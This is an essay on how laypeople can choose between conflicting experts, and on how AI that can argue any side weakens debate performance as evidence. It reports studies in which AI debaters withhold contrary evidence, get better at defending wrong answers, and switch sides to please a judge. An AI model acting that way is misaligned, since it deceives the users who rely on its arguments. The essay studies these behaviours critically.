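# How laypeople can choose between rival experts when AI can out-argue anyone

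## The problem of choosing between experts one cannot judge

In the novice/two-expert problem, someone who knows little about a subject hears two people presented as experts contradict each other about it and has to decide whom to believe. The problem belongs to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with how people get knowledge from one another. Philosophers have mostly looked for an answer in what an outsider can observe about the experts: how well each argues, who agrees with them, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right. AI systems can now write a capable argument for almost any conclusion, which has made some of these observations harder to interpret.

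A debate between two professors about nitrogen oxides, on the German talk show *Anne Will* on 27 January 2019, shows the problem in its ordinary form. The European Union's legal limit was 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and German politicians had been discussing bans on diesel cars in cities because of it. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, held that minor breaches of the limit did no harm. He had argued in print that if they did, regular smokers, who inhale a million times the concentration, would be dead within months. Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist, disagreed. *Experts*, by the philosopher Grundmann, describes Köhler as quick and pointed, Wichmann as arguing awkwardly from numbers and countless studies, and the audience as baffled by the end. Grundmann thinks Köhler performed better even though he was in a worse position to know. Köhler directed a hospital and had never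 worked on the question, while Wichmann did research on the toxic effects of these gases and most specialists shared his view.

Reading the studies would have settled little for a viewer who could not judge epidemiological methods. The position paper that started the dispute drew on 400 of them, and Köhler's complaint was that the epidemiologists had confused correlation with causation. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes the same predicament in his own case. He could follow a study of how mass media affect voters but could not assess its merits, and he doubted that any amount of effort would get him through the mathematics behind relativity. He says a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the illness and then make his own diagnosis, because his inquiry would be cruder than either doctor's. Specialists are in the same position outside their own specialty.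 Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

### The terms

Goldman (2001) defines a novice as someone who has no opinions in a field, or none she trusts enough to judge its experts by. Whether someone is a novice depends on the field, and Wichmann is presumably a novice about quarks. Scientists can check each other by comparing answers. A chemist can trust a colleague more when the colleague's answers match her own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A novice can't do this because she has no answers of her own that she trusts enough. Goldman also assumes that time, cost or ability will keep her a novice until after she has to decide.

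Her two advisers are putative experts, meaning people or AI systems presented as experts, whether or not they are. Goldman proposes that a real expert in a field has many true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them to new questions. He adds a minimum standard, which he admits is vague, so that someone only slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public doesn't qualify. He also allows a weaker sense of "expert" that covers someone who thoroughly knows the evidence and the state of opinion in a field but is largely wrong about its main questions.

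Grundmann objects to definitions of expertise that count true beliefs. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend who instantly answers anything he asks. Max can come up with more mathematical truths than almost anybody, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore requires that an expert have more evidence than most people, reason better from it, and be competent as a result. Goldman's mention of skills partly excludes Max too, so the two definitions are more similar than they first appear.

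A cue is something a novice can observe that may indicate which expert is right. Cues have to come from statements she can check. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can check its truth, now or later, and esoteric if she cannot, either because she does not understand it or because she has no way to test it. For a television viewer, the claim that nitrogen oxides harm elderly people at concentrations below the limit is esoteric. But she can check that Köhler ran a hospital and did no research on nitrogen oxides, which according to Grundmann a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric. A prediction that a comet will be visible next month is esoteric today, but next month anyone can check it by looking at the sky.

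### From Plato's doctor to Goldman's reply

The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The examiner would have to question both about health and disease and judge whether their answers were true and their treatments right, which requires knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that people can recognise a genuine practitioner only in their own craft, which does not help a patient. He assumes that the only way to test a doctor is to assess the doctor's medical claims and treatments, and the later debate is about whether there is another way.

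Hardwig thinks a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, and that this makes the layperson's belief rational even if he cannot understand the expert's reasons. But this works only when there is one expert or the experts agree. When they disagree, Hardwig grants that the layperson "will have no method" for deciding. The layperson must suspend judgement or, if he cannot, settle on a belief in a way Hardwig admits is not rational. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts blind.

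Goldman replies that a novice's trust in an expert need not be entirely blind. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. You have some reason to believe him. If you then open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and facing away from the road, you lose that reason because you have learned something about the speaker, though nothing about the cars he described. Similarly, a novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion (Goldman calls them R) but have her own reasons (R\*) for thinking that one expert has better grounds than the other.

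She needs such reasons because a general policy of trust is not enough to choose between the professors. Tyler Burge and other philosophers of testimony hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reason not to. That principle may entitle her to believe either professor taken alone, but it cannot entitle her to believe both.

The distance between Hardwig and Goldman is smaller than the word "blind" suggests. Hardwig himself allowed that a layperson may ask other experts to rank the candidates, though he thought this only lengthened the chain of dependence, and that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has an interest in the answer. Goldman makes a systematic inquiry out of these exceptions. He lists five sources of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

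- The two experts give arguments for their own views and against each other's, and the novice can watch how they do.
- Additional putative experts may agree with one side or the other.
- "Meta-experts", people who appraise experts, may rate one of the two more highly, and Goldman counts degrees and professional accreditation as ratings of this kind.
- One expert may have interests or biases that bear on the question.
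- Each expert has a track record, meaning past answers that the novice can compare with what later proved true.

### How much a cue is worth

A cue is evidence for a claim only if it turns up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. Multiplying by it turns the odds a person gave the claim beforehand into the odds she should give it afterwards:

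odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose a novice thinks a claim about a new drug is as likely to be true as false, and then learns that a laboratory has endorsed it. Suppose the laboratory endorses 80 of every 100 true claims it assesses, and 20 of every 100 false ones. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. A more sceptical novice, who began by giving the claim a 20 per cent probability (odds of 1:4), arrives at odds of 1:1.

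If the laboratory were less careful and also endorsed 80 of every 100 false claims, the ratio would be 1. Its endorsement would look the same but would no longer be evidence, so neither novice should become more or less confident in the claim. If the ratio were below 1, an endorsement would count against the claim.

Novices seldom have figures like these, but they can sometimes work out whether a cue's ratio is likely to be above 1 and what sort of change would lower it.

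### What AI changes

The first source on Goldman's list is vulnerable to such a change. Goldman suggests that a novice may learn something from dialectical superiority, his term for when a debater offers apparent rebuttals to her rival's points while her own go unanswered. As Köhler's evening on television illustrates, people could seem to win a debate from a weak position long before language models existed, but it took a quick wit and usually some preparation. A language model can write the case against the nitrogen oxide limit in seconds, with a reply to each objection, and can do the same for the case in favour.

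Manufactured dialectical superiority is dialectical superiority that someone can produce for a claim whether the claim is true or false. If it is exactly as easy to produce for false claims as for true ones, the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio are equal, so the ratio is 1. Experiments are needed to determine how close current AI systems come to this.

When a human expert uses an AI to help her argue, a novice can still look up her credentials and career, but the quick rebuttals may be the machine's. *Experts or Authorities?* (2023), a working paper on whether AI systems can have expertise, denies that they can have it on their own. The published version adds that a person who makes such a system part of her own thinking forms a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be an expert. That may well describe a radiologist who knows when to overrule her software, but not someone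 who reads out answers he could not have reached, who is much closer to Grundmann's Max. An audience may find it hard to tell the two apart. Researchers have begun to study trust in expert advisers when AI has a part in the advice, as in *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026).

The AI may also be one of the rivals. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation, and the chatbot the patient consults that evening recommends against it. The cues about whom to trust do not clearly favour either. The doctor has a licence and perhaps a fee at stake. The chatbot has neither, but its developer has commercial interests, and it can keep replying for as long as the patient keeps asking.

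Finally, two AI systems may contradict each other, with no human expert involved. The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls this the "subject/2-AI" problem, as Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on how social epistemology should treat AI. As in Goldman's problem, the novice has to decide which of the two is more trustworthy in a field she does not know.

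Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an expert or testify. On most accounts, testimony requires an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if a person accepts responsibility for them. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible ordinary testifier. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend AI as a possible source of epistemic authority and see no need to choose between calling it an instrument and calling it an expert. Whichever view is right, the patient with two conflicting pieces of advice still has to choose between them. The same kind of problem arises when two thermometers disagree, even though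 thermometers don't testify.

Bell proposes leaving the definitions alone and reasoning about an AI as if it were a human giving testimony, except where a known difference between them affects the question. He borrows the conditions for a sound analogy from Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science. The human and the machine must share observable features, those features must be what makes the human worth relying on, and no known difference may break that connection in the machine. Track record easily meets these conditions, since a history of correct answers bears on whether the next answer is correct, whatever produced it. Bell names consensus, track record, and evidence of interests and biases as the properties that matter when choosing between two AI systems. All three come from Goldman, but Bell does not include argument, which Goldman put first.

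## How winning an argument was supposed to show expertise

Goldman describes two ways a novice can learn from watching two experts argue. In direct argumentative justification, she follows one expert's argument well enough to see that its premises are true and strongly support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, she notices that one expert is handling the dispute better and takes that as a sign that he knows more. Goldman thinks the indirect kind can be available even to a novice who can't judge the arguments themselves.

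### Why the argument itself seldom settles the matter

A novice often never sees the experts' arguments. Experts tend to defend their views in journals and at conferences, and the public gets only the conclusion or a newspaper's summary of the reasons. Even if she could read the whole exchange, she would find few arguments as accessible as Köhler's point that smokers survive far higher concentrations of nitrogen oxides.

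A viewer still can't check how much nitrogen oxide a cigarette delivers, so the main premise is esoteric for her. If she accepts the figure, she has to judge how well it supports the conclusion. That depends on whether smokers resemble the elderly and sick people who breathe city air, and on whether a gas inhaled in short bursts acts on the lungs like one inhaled all day. Köhler will say the support is strong and Wichmann will say it is weak, so she is back to choosing between them. There may also be facts that undermine the argument, which philosophers call defeaters, and further facts that undermine the defeaters. She knows far fewer of these than a specialist does, so she can conclude very little from failing to think of an objection.

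A layperson can spot some flaws in an expert's argument, such as a contradiction. But Scott Brewer, a legal scholar who wrote about judges, juries and scientific witnesses in 1998, thinks that only a small proportion of experts' lapses in reasoning are obvious enough for a layperson to catch. She would probably miss a mistake in handling complex statistics. Direct justification is therefore possible for a novice but rare. She needs it most when a second expert disputes the evidence, but that is also when it is hardest to get.

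### From rebuttals to a probable truth

The indirect route starts from a pattern in the exchange. Suppose Dr Roth offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence Dr Weiss presents, but Weiss never offers one to Roth's. The novice cannot tell whether Roth's rebuttals are correct, or how strongly his unanswered evidence supports his conclusion. But she can see which points got a reply and which did not, and so can see that Roth has dialectical superiority.

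She then makes two inferences. The first is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what one has observed. Roth always has an answer and Weiss does not, and a good explanation is that Roth has more information about the subject, a better method for working with it, or both. The second inference is that Roth's conclusion is probably correct, because someone with more expertise on a question is more likely to answer it correctly.

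The novice is explaining the behaviour of two people, not anything about nitrogen oxides. A juror does much the same when two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime he did not see. He can find out whether each of them was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can make similar checks on intellectual experts, and he proposes looking first at how their argument unfolds. The argument can give the novice a reason to think that Roth has better grounds than Weiss. She must have heard some of Roth's premises, but she doesn't have to be able to tell whether they are true.

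Goldman says that dialectical superiority does not mean "merely greater debating skill". The evidence is that Roth answers Weiss's points, however well or badly he delivers the answers. Quick, smooth answers may also suggest that Roth already knew those points and had thought about them. But Goldman calls quickness and smoothness problematic indicators, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without being better informed. He considers even the pattern of rebuttals inconclusive.

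Some invented numbers show how much of the evidence gets through both steps. Suppose that the better expert wins three debates in four. Suppose also that when two experts flatly contradict each other, so that exactly one is right, it is the better expert four times in five, and that winning has no connection with being right except through expertise. The winner is then right in two kinds of case. Either he is the better expert and the better expert is right, or he is the lesser expert and the better expert is wrong:

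probability that the winner is right = (0.75 × 0.80) + (0.25 × 0.20) = 0.65

A novice who began with no preference should end up 65 per cent confident in the winner's conclusion, which is lower than either figure used in the calculation. If the better expert won only half of all debates, her confidence would stay at 50 per cent.

Each step can also fail for reasons unrelated to the odds. Weiss may have stayed silent because she thought the point too weak to deserve a reply, or because the moderator cut her off. The second step also assumes that Roth says what he believes. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, separates who has more expertise from whether an expert is telling the audience the truest thing he can. A real expert can have a reason to mislead. Watching Roth win does not rule that out, which is one reason Goldman also lists interests and biases among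 his sources of evidence.

### Demeanour for sale

Brewer's main objection, as Goldman reports it, is that demeanour, the way an expert comes across, is an especially untrustworthy guide wherever there is a lucrative market for it. Such a market existed in the days of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, and exists now in legal systems where each side brings its own experts. A lawyer can interview several qualified people, hire the one who seems most assured, and rehearse him. The other side can do the same, so the more convincing witness may simply have been the more expensive one. The parties also have plenty of candidates to choose from. The US Supreme Court remarked in 1858 that contradictory opinions from professed experts could be obtained in any quantity.

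There is a little evidence that jurors respond to demeanour. The Jury Expert, a periodical on juries, cites interviews that Berger published in 1997, in which jurors from a medical malpractice case said that the doctor's demeanour on the witness stand had influenced them but the content of the expert testimony had not. The interviews cover only one trial, and people do not always know what influenced them.

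Brewer thinks that when rival experts are sincere and have roughly equal credentials, a non-expert choosing between them will on average do no better than by tossing a coin. Legal scholars have not settled the question, and Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* examines several proposals for how people without scientific training might weigh conflicting experts.

The best reply to Brewer is that demeanour was never central to the proposal. Goldman himself warns about quickness and smoothness, and he cites Brewer in a footnote to that warning, apparently in agreement. A novice can also remove most of the demeanour by reading a transcript of the debate instead of watching it, and she can still see which points received an answer. So Brewer's objection is a good reason to ignore polish, but it doesn't discredit the pattern of rebuttals as evidence of expertise unless money can buy rebuttals too.

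### The prepared advocate

Guerrero thinks people can be coached to look like the better expert in an argument. He is concerned with situations in which the expert's interests may differ from the listener's, as they may with salespeople, politicians, lawyers and sometimes doctors. People in these positions have a motive to appear more expert than their rivals. He says a good coach would train her expert to respond confidently to every objection, including those he has no substantive answer to. Since the audience cannot judge the substance, Guerrero sees virtually no limit to how well this can work.

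His description of dialectical superiority is looser than Goldman's original. It includes speaking fluently and not seeming rattled, so part of his criticism applies to signs that Goldman already distrusted. The confident non-answer is a more serious problem, because the novice can look only for an *ostensible* rebuttal, and an empty reply delivered as if it were an answer looks like a rebuttal to someone who cannot assess it.

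Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks good rebuttals show familiarity with the issue and rhetorical skill. In debates about climate change, he expects sophisticated debaters to have convincing replies whether they are real experts or work for the industry. He suspects that such disputes last as long as they do partly because both sides seem to have good answers. The familiarity he describes is close to Goldman's weak sense of "expert", which a person can meet while being largely wrong. Someone who has read the whole literature in order to dispute it would qualify. If debate reveals only this kind of expertise, a novice can infer that someone who debates well is an expert, but has little reason to expect that person's conclusion to be true.

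Levy goes further and says that well-prepared debaters should outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He gives no measurements, and the claim is surely too strong. If it were true, losing would be a sign of expertise. With the numbers above, if the better expert always lost, the winner would have a 20 per cent chance of being right. A novice who knew she was watching a scientist debate a professional advocate should then side with the loser, but novices usually do not know which kind of debate they are watching.

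The person in the wrong may even have the easier job. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, imagines a scientist debating someone who believes that the Earth is flat. People widely cite only a limited number of grounds for a round Earth, so the flat-Earther can prepare a plausible reply to each, sound or not. The scientist has to be ready for a virtually unlimited number of unsound arguments. A referee for the journal objected that flat-Earthers have favourite arguments, for which a scientist could prepare. Harris replies that the flat-Earther will just respond to her answers by improvising another claim, unconstrained by the facts. He concludes that winning a debate is often a sign of unsound arguments.

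His case depends heavily on surprise and time pressure. Given a week and a library, the scientist could answer most of what had stumped her on stage. Experts also have such exchanges in writing, but Harris points out that following one to the end takes a layperson a good deal of effort. Live debates are easier to follow, but Harris thinks laypeople rarely get to judge one, and Guerrero also notes that they may not always have the chance.

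Despite these objections, winning an argument can still be some evidence of expertise. Levy grants that the cue separates people who know an issue from people with little familiarity with it, and those who can argue from those who cannot. It will therefore expose an impostor who hasn't studied the issue, but it won't help much in a long-running public controversy, where most such speakers have dropped out. Guerrero grants that the cue might work better where nobody has a strategic interest in the outcome. If two engineers with nothing to gain disagree about why a bridge has cracked, probably neither has been coached, and if one keeps running out of answers, that may be informative. Real experts can also prepare. If both sides were equally well coached, the remaining difference between them could reflect the strength of their cases, provided that a stronger case makes for better rebuttals.

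Levy argues that a novice can't improve her odds by counting only the replies that really meet the point, because telling a real rebuttal from an apparent one requires an understanding of the issues. He compares a novice who attempts it to a specialist who passes judgement outside his own field. This seems to me the most damaging of the objections, because if she counts every apparent reply she will include empty ones, and she lacks the expertise to sort them.

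### Marking down the expert who does not answer

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks less of the listener. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she wants laypeople to assess a speaker's expertise, honesty, and epistemic responsibility. She offers a ranking of credentials for judging expertise. By responsibility she means being answerable to other inquirers. She considers speakers dogmatic if they keep making a claim while ignoring counterevidence from people with relevant expertise, and arrogant if they expect others to believe a claim on their say-so and refuse to account for it. She thinks neither kind of speaker deserves trust.

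One sign of irresponsibility is what she calls dialogic irrationality, which is repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils running from a four-legged hoofed animal to the modern whale, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head and become a blowhole. The man then repeats his claim, and even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not responded to the evidence.

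But suppose he had said that two of the animals in the series cannot be ancestors of whales because they are reptiles. The claim is false, but it has the form of a rational response, and Anderson accepts that a layperson could not then fault him for dialogic irrationality.

Failing to reply to a refutation is therefore much stronger evidence that a speaker is unreliable than replying is that she is reliable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 in 100 reliable speakers merely repeat themselves when someone refutes them, and that 40 in 100 unreliable speakers do. Repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 5 to 40, or one eighth, so a listener who gave the speaker a 50 per cent chance of being reliable should lower that to about 11 per cent. If she does reply, the ratio is 95 to 60, or about 1.6, which raises the chance from 50 to only 61 per cent. If unreliable speakers learned to produce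 what looks like a reply as often as reliable ones do, both ratios would be 1, and neither result would change the listener's estimate.

Anderson's other signs of irresponsibility lie outside the debate itself. They include refusing without good reason to share data, taking a theory to the press before taking it to other specialists, and promoting ideas in other fields that the public generally knows to be baseless. She applies this kind of test to global warming. A survey of the peer-reviewed literature had found no papers that rejected the theory. She infers that the dissenters, though eager to talk to journalists, had either not submitted their views to peer review or failed to get them through it, and quick thinking on television would not make up for either failure.

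An expert's silence can also mislead. An astronomer who declines to debate another flat-Earther may look dogmatic, while her challenger, who offers to debate anyone, looks open-minded. Harris argues that legitimate experts often appear to have intellectual vices, while non-experts appear to have virtues, and that experts who tried to look more open would probably become less reliable. Anderson's partial answer is that the scientific community spends a lot of time refuting theories far outside its consensus, so a listener can look for a reply from the field even if one astronomer won't give it. Anderson says the test does not apply when the listener cannot verify that the two sides ever engaged with each other.

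### What the inference depends on

Roth's dialectical superiority is evidence of his expertise only if good rebuttals are harder to produce without expertise. Otherwise, expertise isn't the best explanation of his performance. His superiority is evidence that his conclusion is true only if either he is also sincere and his expertise makes him more likely to be right, or good rebuttals are harder to produce for someone who is wrong. An industry consultant with a doctorate and twenty years in the field has the expertise to produce good rebuttals, so when he defends a false claim, he is held back only if false claims are harder to defend well.

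Goldman does not state the assumption in these terms, but it was reasonable in 2001. Anyone who wanted to answer ten objections in a row about the toxicology of nitrogen oxides had to study the subject or find someone who had. Guerrero and Levy argue that preparation reduces the first difficulty, and Harris argues that the second can be reversed, making the truth harder to defend. All of them argue from examples, and none measures either difficulty.

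## What a won argument proves when either side can be argued well

If a language model makes good rebuttals easy for everyone, winning an argument seems to lose its value as a cue. The reasoning runs like this:

1. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false.
2. An AI system can win an argument for a false claim as well as for a true one.
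3. So an AI system's win is no evidence for the claim it defended.

Premise 1 only restates the idea behind the likelihood ratio. It applies to the win, not to what comes up during the debate. If an AI system defending the nitrogen oxide limit mentions that Köhler never did research on these gases, a listener can look that up and use what she learns, whoever wins.

A win may still show that the system is familiar with the subject, as Levy thinks it does for human debaters, even if it doesn't show that the system's conclusion is true.

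### Winning often and winning equally often

Premise 2 could mean that an AI system can win for either side, which is plainly true of current systems, or that it wins equally often for both. The conclusion follows only from the second reading. A good defence lawyer, for example, can get guilty clients acquitted and still win more often with innocent ones.

Suppose a novice gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true and then watches someone defend it. The table shows how likely she should then think the claim is, depending on which of three hypothetical debaters she watched.

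| Debater | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Probability of the claim after a win | Probability after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| AI, equally good on both sides | 95% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI, slightly better when right | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |

At the rates in the bottom row, an AI that defends 100 true claims and 100 false ones wins 95 debates for true claims and 90 for false ones. A win should therefore raise the novice's confidence in a claim only from 50% to about 51%. The AI loses the other 15 debates, and only 5 of those losses are for true claims, so a loss should lower her confidence to about 33%.

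A loss can therefore remain informative even when a win is almost uninformative, and this difference may grow as systems improve. If an AI won 99.9 per cent of the time when right and 99 per cent when wrong, her probability that it was right would be 0.502 after a win and 0.09 after a loss, though she would hardly ever see it lose.

The same figures apply to the AI's opponent. If Wichmann debated the AI in the bottom row and lost, viewers should trust his position only slightly less, since he would probably have lost even if he was right. If he won, viewers who started at even odds should put the chance that he is right at 67 per cent.

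Many wins with small ratios can together be strong evidence, but only if the wins are independent. At 95 against 90, a novice would need 16 independent wins to be as confident as a single win by the human debater makes her. Asking the same system to argue its case 16 times would not give her independent wins, because whatever let it win once for a false claim would probably let it win again.

AI also makes human wins less informative when the audience cannot tell who had help. Suppose a viewer thinks a speaker is equally likely to be the unaided human in the table or someone reading out replies from the AI that argues both sides equally well. She should then expect the speaker to win 82.5 per cent of the time when right and 62.5 per cent when wrong. A win raises her confidence that the speaker is right to only 57 per cent, even if the speaker had no help.

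The truth advantage is how much easier it is to argue successfully for true claims than for false ones. It was large in at least one experiment, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single adviser, either a person or an AI system, argued to a judge for one answer to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Judges accepted the AI's answer 74 per cent of the time when it was right and only 13 per cent of the time when it was wrong. By the arithmetic above, a novice who started at even odds should have been 85 per cent confident in the AI's answer after it won the argument. Human advisers were far better at defending wrong answers, which judges accepted 40 per cent of the time.

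The gap did not last as systems became more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people's existing opinions affect their supervision of AI, describes 2024 experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. Each adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the stronger advisers must have improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

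Part of the skill of arguing is leaving out evidence against your side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an adviser defending a wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have refuted it. The judges' most common mistake by far was failing to get the key evidence from such an adviser. They were too trusting much less often.

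So premise 2 was false of some systems in 2023, and finding out whether it is true of a system today requires measurement. Even where premise 2 is exactly true, the conclusion follows only with a further assumption about how the system came to defend that side.

### Who chose the side

A listener who hears an AI system argue successfully for a claim has observed two things: the system took that side, and it won. Each has a likelihood ratio, and the two multiply:

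total ratio = (probability that it takes this side if the claim is true ÷ probability that it does if the claim is false) × (probability that it wins for a true claim ÷ probability that it wins for a false one)

If an arguer is equally likely to win whether its side is right or wrong, as the relevant reading of premise 2 requires, the likelihood ratio for winning is exactly 1. Any evidence a won argument gives about which side is right then comes from the arguer's choice of side.

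If a coin toss decides the side, the ratio for the choice is also 1, and the listener learns nothing. Researchers often assign sides this way in experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people questioned Claude Opus 4.5 as it defended an assigned statement about an unfamiliar technology. They were right 51 per cent of the time before the conversation and 49 per cent afterwards. When half the listeners hear the truth defended and half hear a falsehood, accuracy will be about 50 per cent if the AI wins equally often with each.

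The result is different if the system first investigates the question and then defends whatever answer it reaches. Suppose it reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. It will then defend the claim 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, so a listener who began at even odds should end up 80 per cent confident in the answer it defends. That confidence comes entirely from the system's choice of side, so she could have asked for its answer and skipped the argument.

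Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, come close to testing whether winning an argument is evidence of being right. They asked a language model two-option questions directly, then looked at the conversations in which it argued for the answer it had given. That answer was correct on 88 per cent of questions about an article, 84 per cent of questions without one, and 71 per cent of questions involving images. The judges, mostly weaker language models, found the model equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Its choice of answer was therefore good evidence, but how persuasively it argued added almost none. People may react differently from these judges.

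A client can also choose which side its AI argues. If a car manufacturer would commission a case against the nitrogen oxide limit whether or not the limit was justified, the fact that its AI argues against the limit has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. But clients sometimes know more than the audience, and then their choice of side can be evidence. Suppose a drug company commissions a public defence for 90 of every 100 safe drugs but only 45 of every 100 unsafe ones, because it is sometimes deterred by the results of its own trials. The existence of a defence then doubles the odds that the drug is safe, however easily the AI wrote it.

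The listener may herself be the client. If she asks a chatbot for the best case against the limit and finds she can't answer it, she chose the conclusion before the system wrote anything, and she might have been just as impressed by the opposite case. An open question is better, but only if the system doesn't guess which answer she would like.

There is some evidence that AI systems choose which side to argue to suit their audience. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four language models to answer moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which the models' answers stayed the same under rewording. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described as someone likely to disagree with its earlier answer, and let it pick a side. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched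 when they were given no description of the judge. These questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would abandon a correct answer to a factual question. But when a system does choose its side this way, its choice reflects the listener's opinions and is no evidence of which side is right.

### Interests as evidence about the choice

A novice seldom sees how an AI system came to defend a conclusion, but she may be able to find out who benefits from that conclusion. Goldman's list already includes interests and biases. He thinks a novice is justified in trusting one expert more than a rival if she has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the first expert, and no other reason to prefer either. An interest can distort even a sincere opinion. Goldman's example of an economic interest is a witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly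 and whose future work depends on how strongly she testifies now.

He supports the point with a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, and studies with pharmaceutical sponsors 5 per cent of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Among 100 company-sponsored studies, at least 45 of the 50 drugs that deserved an unfavourable conclusion did not receive one. A drug that didn't deserve an unfavourable conclusion would then be at most 1.1 times as likely to avoid one as a drug that did. For the non-profit studies, this likelihood ratio could be as high as 4.2.

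That supposition may be wrong. Companies may have sponsored studies mainly of drugs they already expected to do well, in which case unbiased studies could have produced the 5 per cent figure. The numbers Goldman reports don't show whether the verdicts were biased or the drugs were carefully chosen. They do suggest that a novice should listen for an expert who speaks against the sponsor's interest, because an unfavourable conclusion in a company's own study is rare and hard to attribute to the funding.

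A novice using an AI system has to ask what several parties have at stake. The developer trains the model. The deployer, often a different company, builds it into a product and writes standing instructions that users usually can't see. A client or user may then add their own request. Any of them can influence which side the system takes, and they may have salaries or reputations to protect even though the system doesn't.

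If a doctor recommends an operation and a chatbot recommends against it, the patient should weigh their advice differently once she learns that her insurer runs the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot argues against surgery for 95 of every 100 patients who don't need it and 90 of every 100 who do. If she starts at even odds, its argument against her operation should raise her estimate that she can do without surgery to only 51 per cent. If it argued for the operation, at the insurer's expense, she should think it 67 per cent likely that she needs it. She should apply the same test to the doctor, who may earn a fee by operating.

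A deployer can explicitly tell an AI to put winning ahead of honesty. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) told its AI debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty" and that they should use what they knew about the judge to their advantage. This was legitimate in an experiment, but a company could give a sales assistant similar instructions, and the customer, like the experiment's judges, would see only the finished argument.

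Developers have subtler interests. A company that earns more when people keep using its product has a reason to make it agreeable, which could lead to the side-switching described above even if no one wants to promote a particular claim. A developer may also care how its systems describe AI regulation or a competitor. On most questions, such as whether a bridge cracked because of its welds, neither the developer nor the deployer is likely to gain from either answer.

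Goldman observes that an expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to discover, and this is partly true of AI. Users can usually see which company is behind a chatbot, but not the standing instructions it was given. He also warns that a bias shared by a whole discipline is hard for outsiders to detect. Two chatbots from different companies may likewise run on the same developer's model and share any slant it has. Finding no suspicious interest removes one reason to think that a system would have defended its conclusion even if it were false, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is true.

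### When AI helps people sound like experts

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring and investment, where employers and investors judge people partly by what they write. A good cover letter used to suggest that the applicant knew the field, because people who didn't know it found such a letter harder to write. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) conclude in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that employers' judgements can become worse or better when applicants can use generative AI.

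Their model has a sender, who writes a pitch, and a receiver, who wants to know how much expertise the sender has. The quality of the pitch, called the signal *s*, is

s = a + e + G·b + ε

Here *a* is the sender's effort, *e* is her expertise, and ε is random noise. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't, and *b* is the boost that AI gives to this sender's pitch. The receiver knows whether AI is available but not how much it helped any one sender. In the model's equilibrium all senders make the same effort, so the receiver can work out what that effort is and subtract it.

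The receiver then makes her best estimate of each sender's expertise. Cowgill and colleagues measure her error by squaring the difference between the estimate and the truth. Averaged over all senders, the loss is

average loss = (1 − ρ²)σ²

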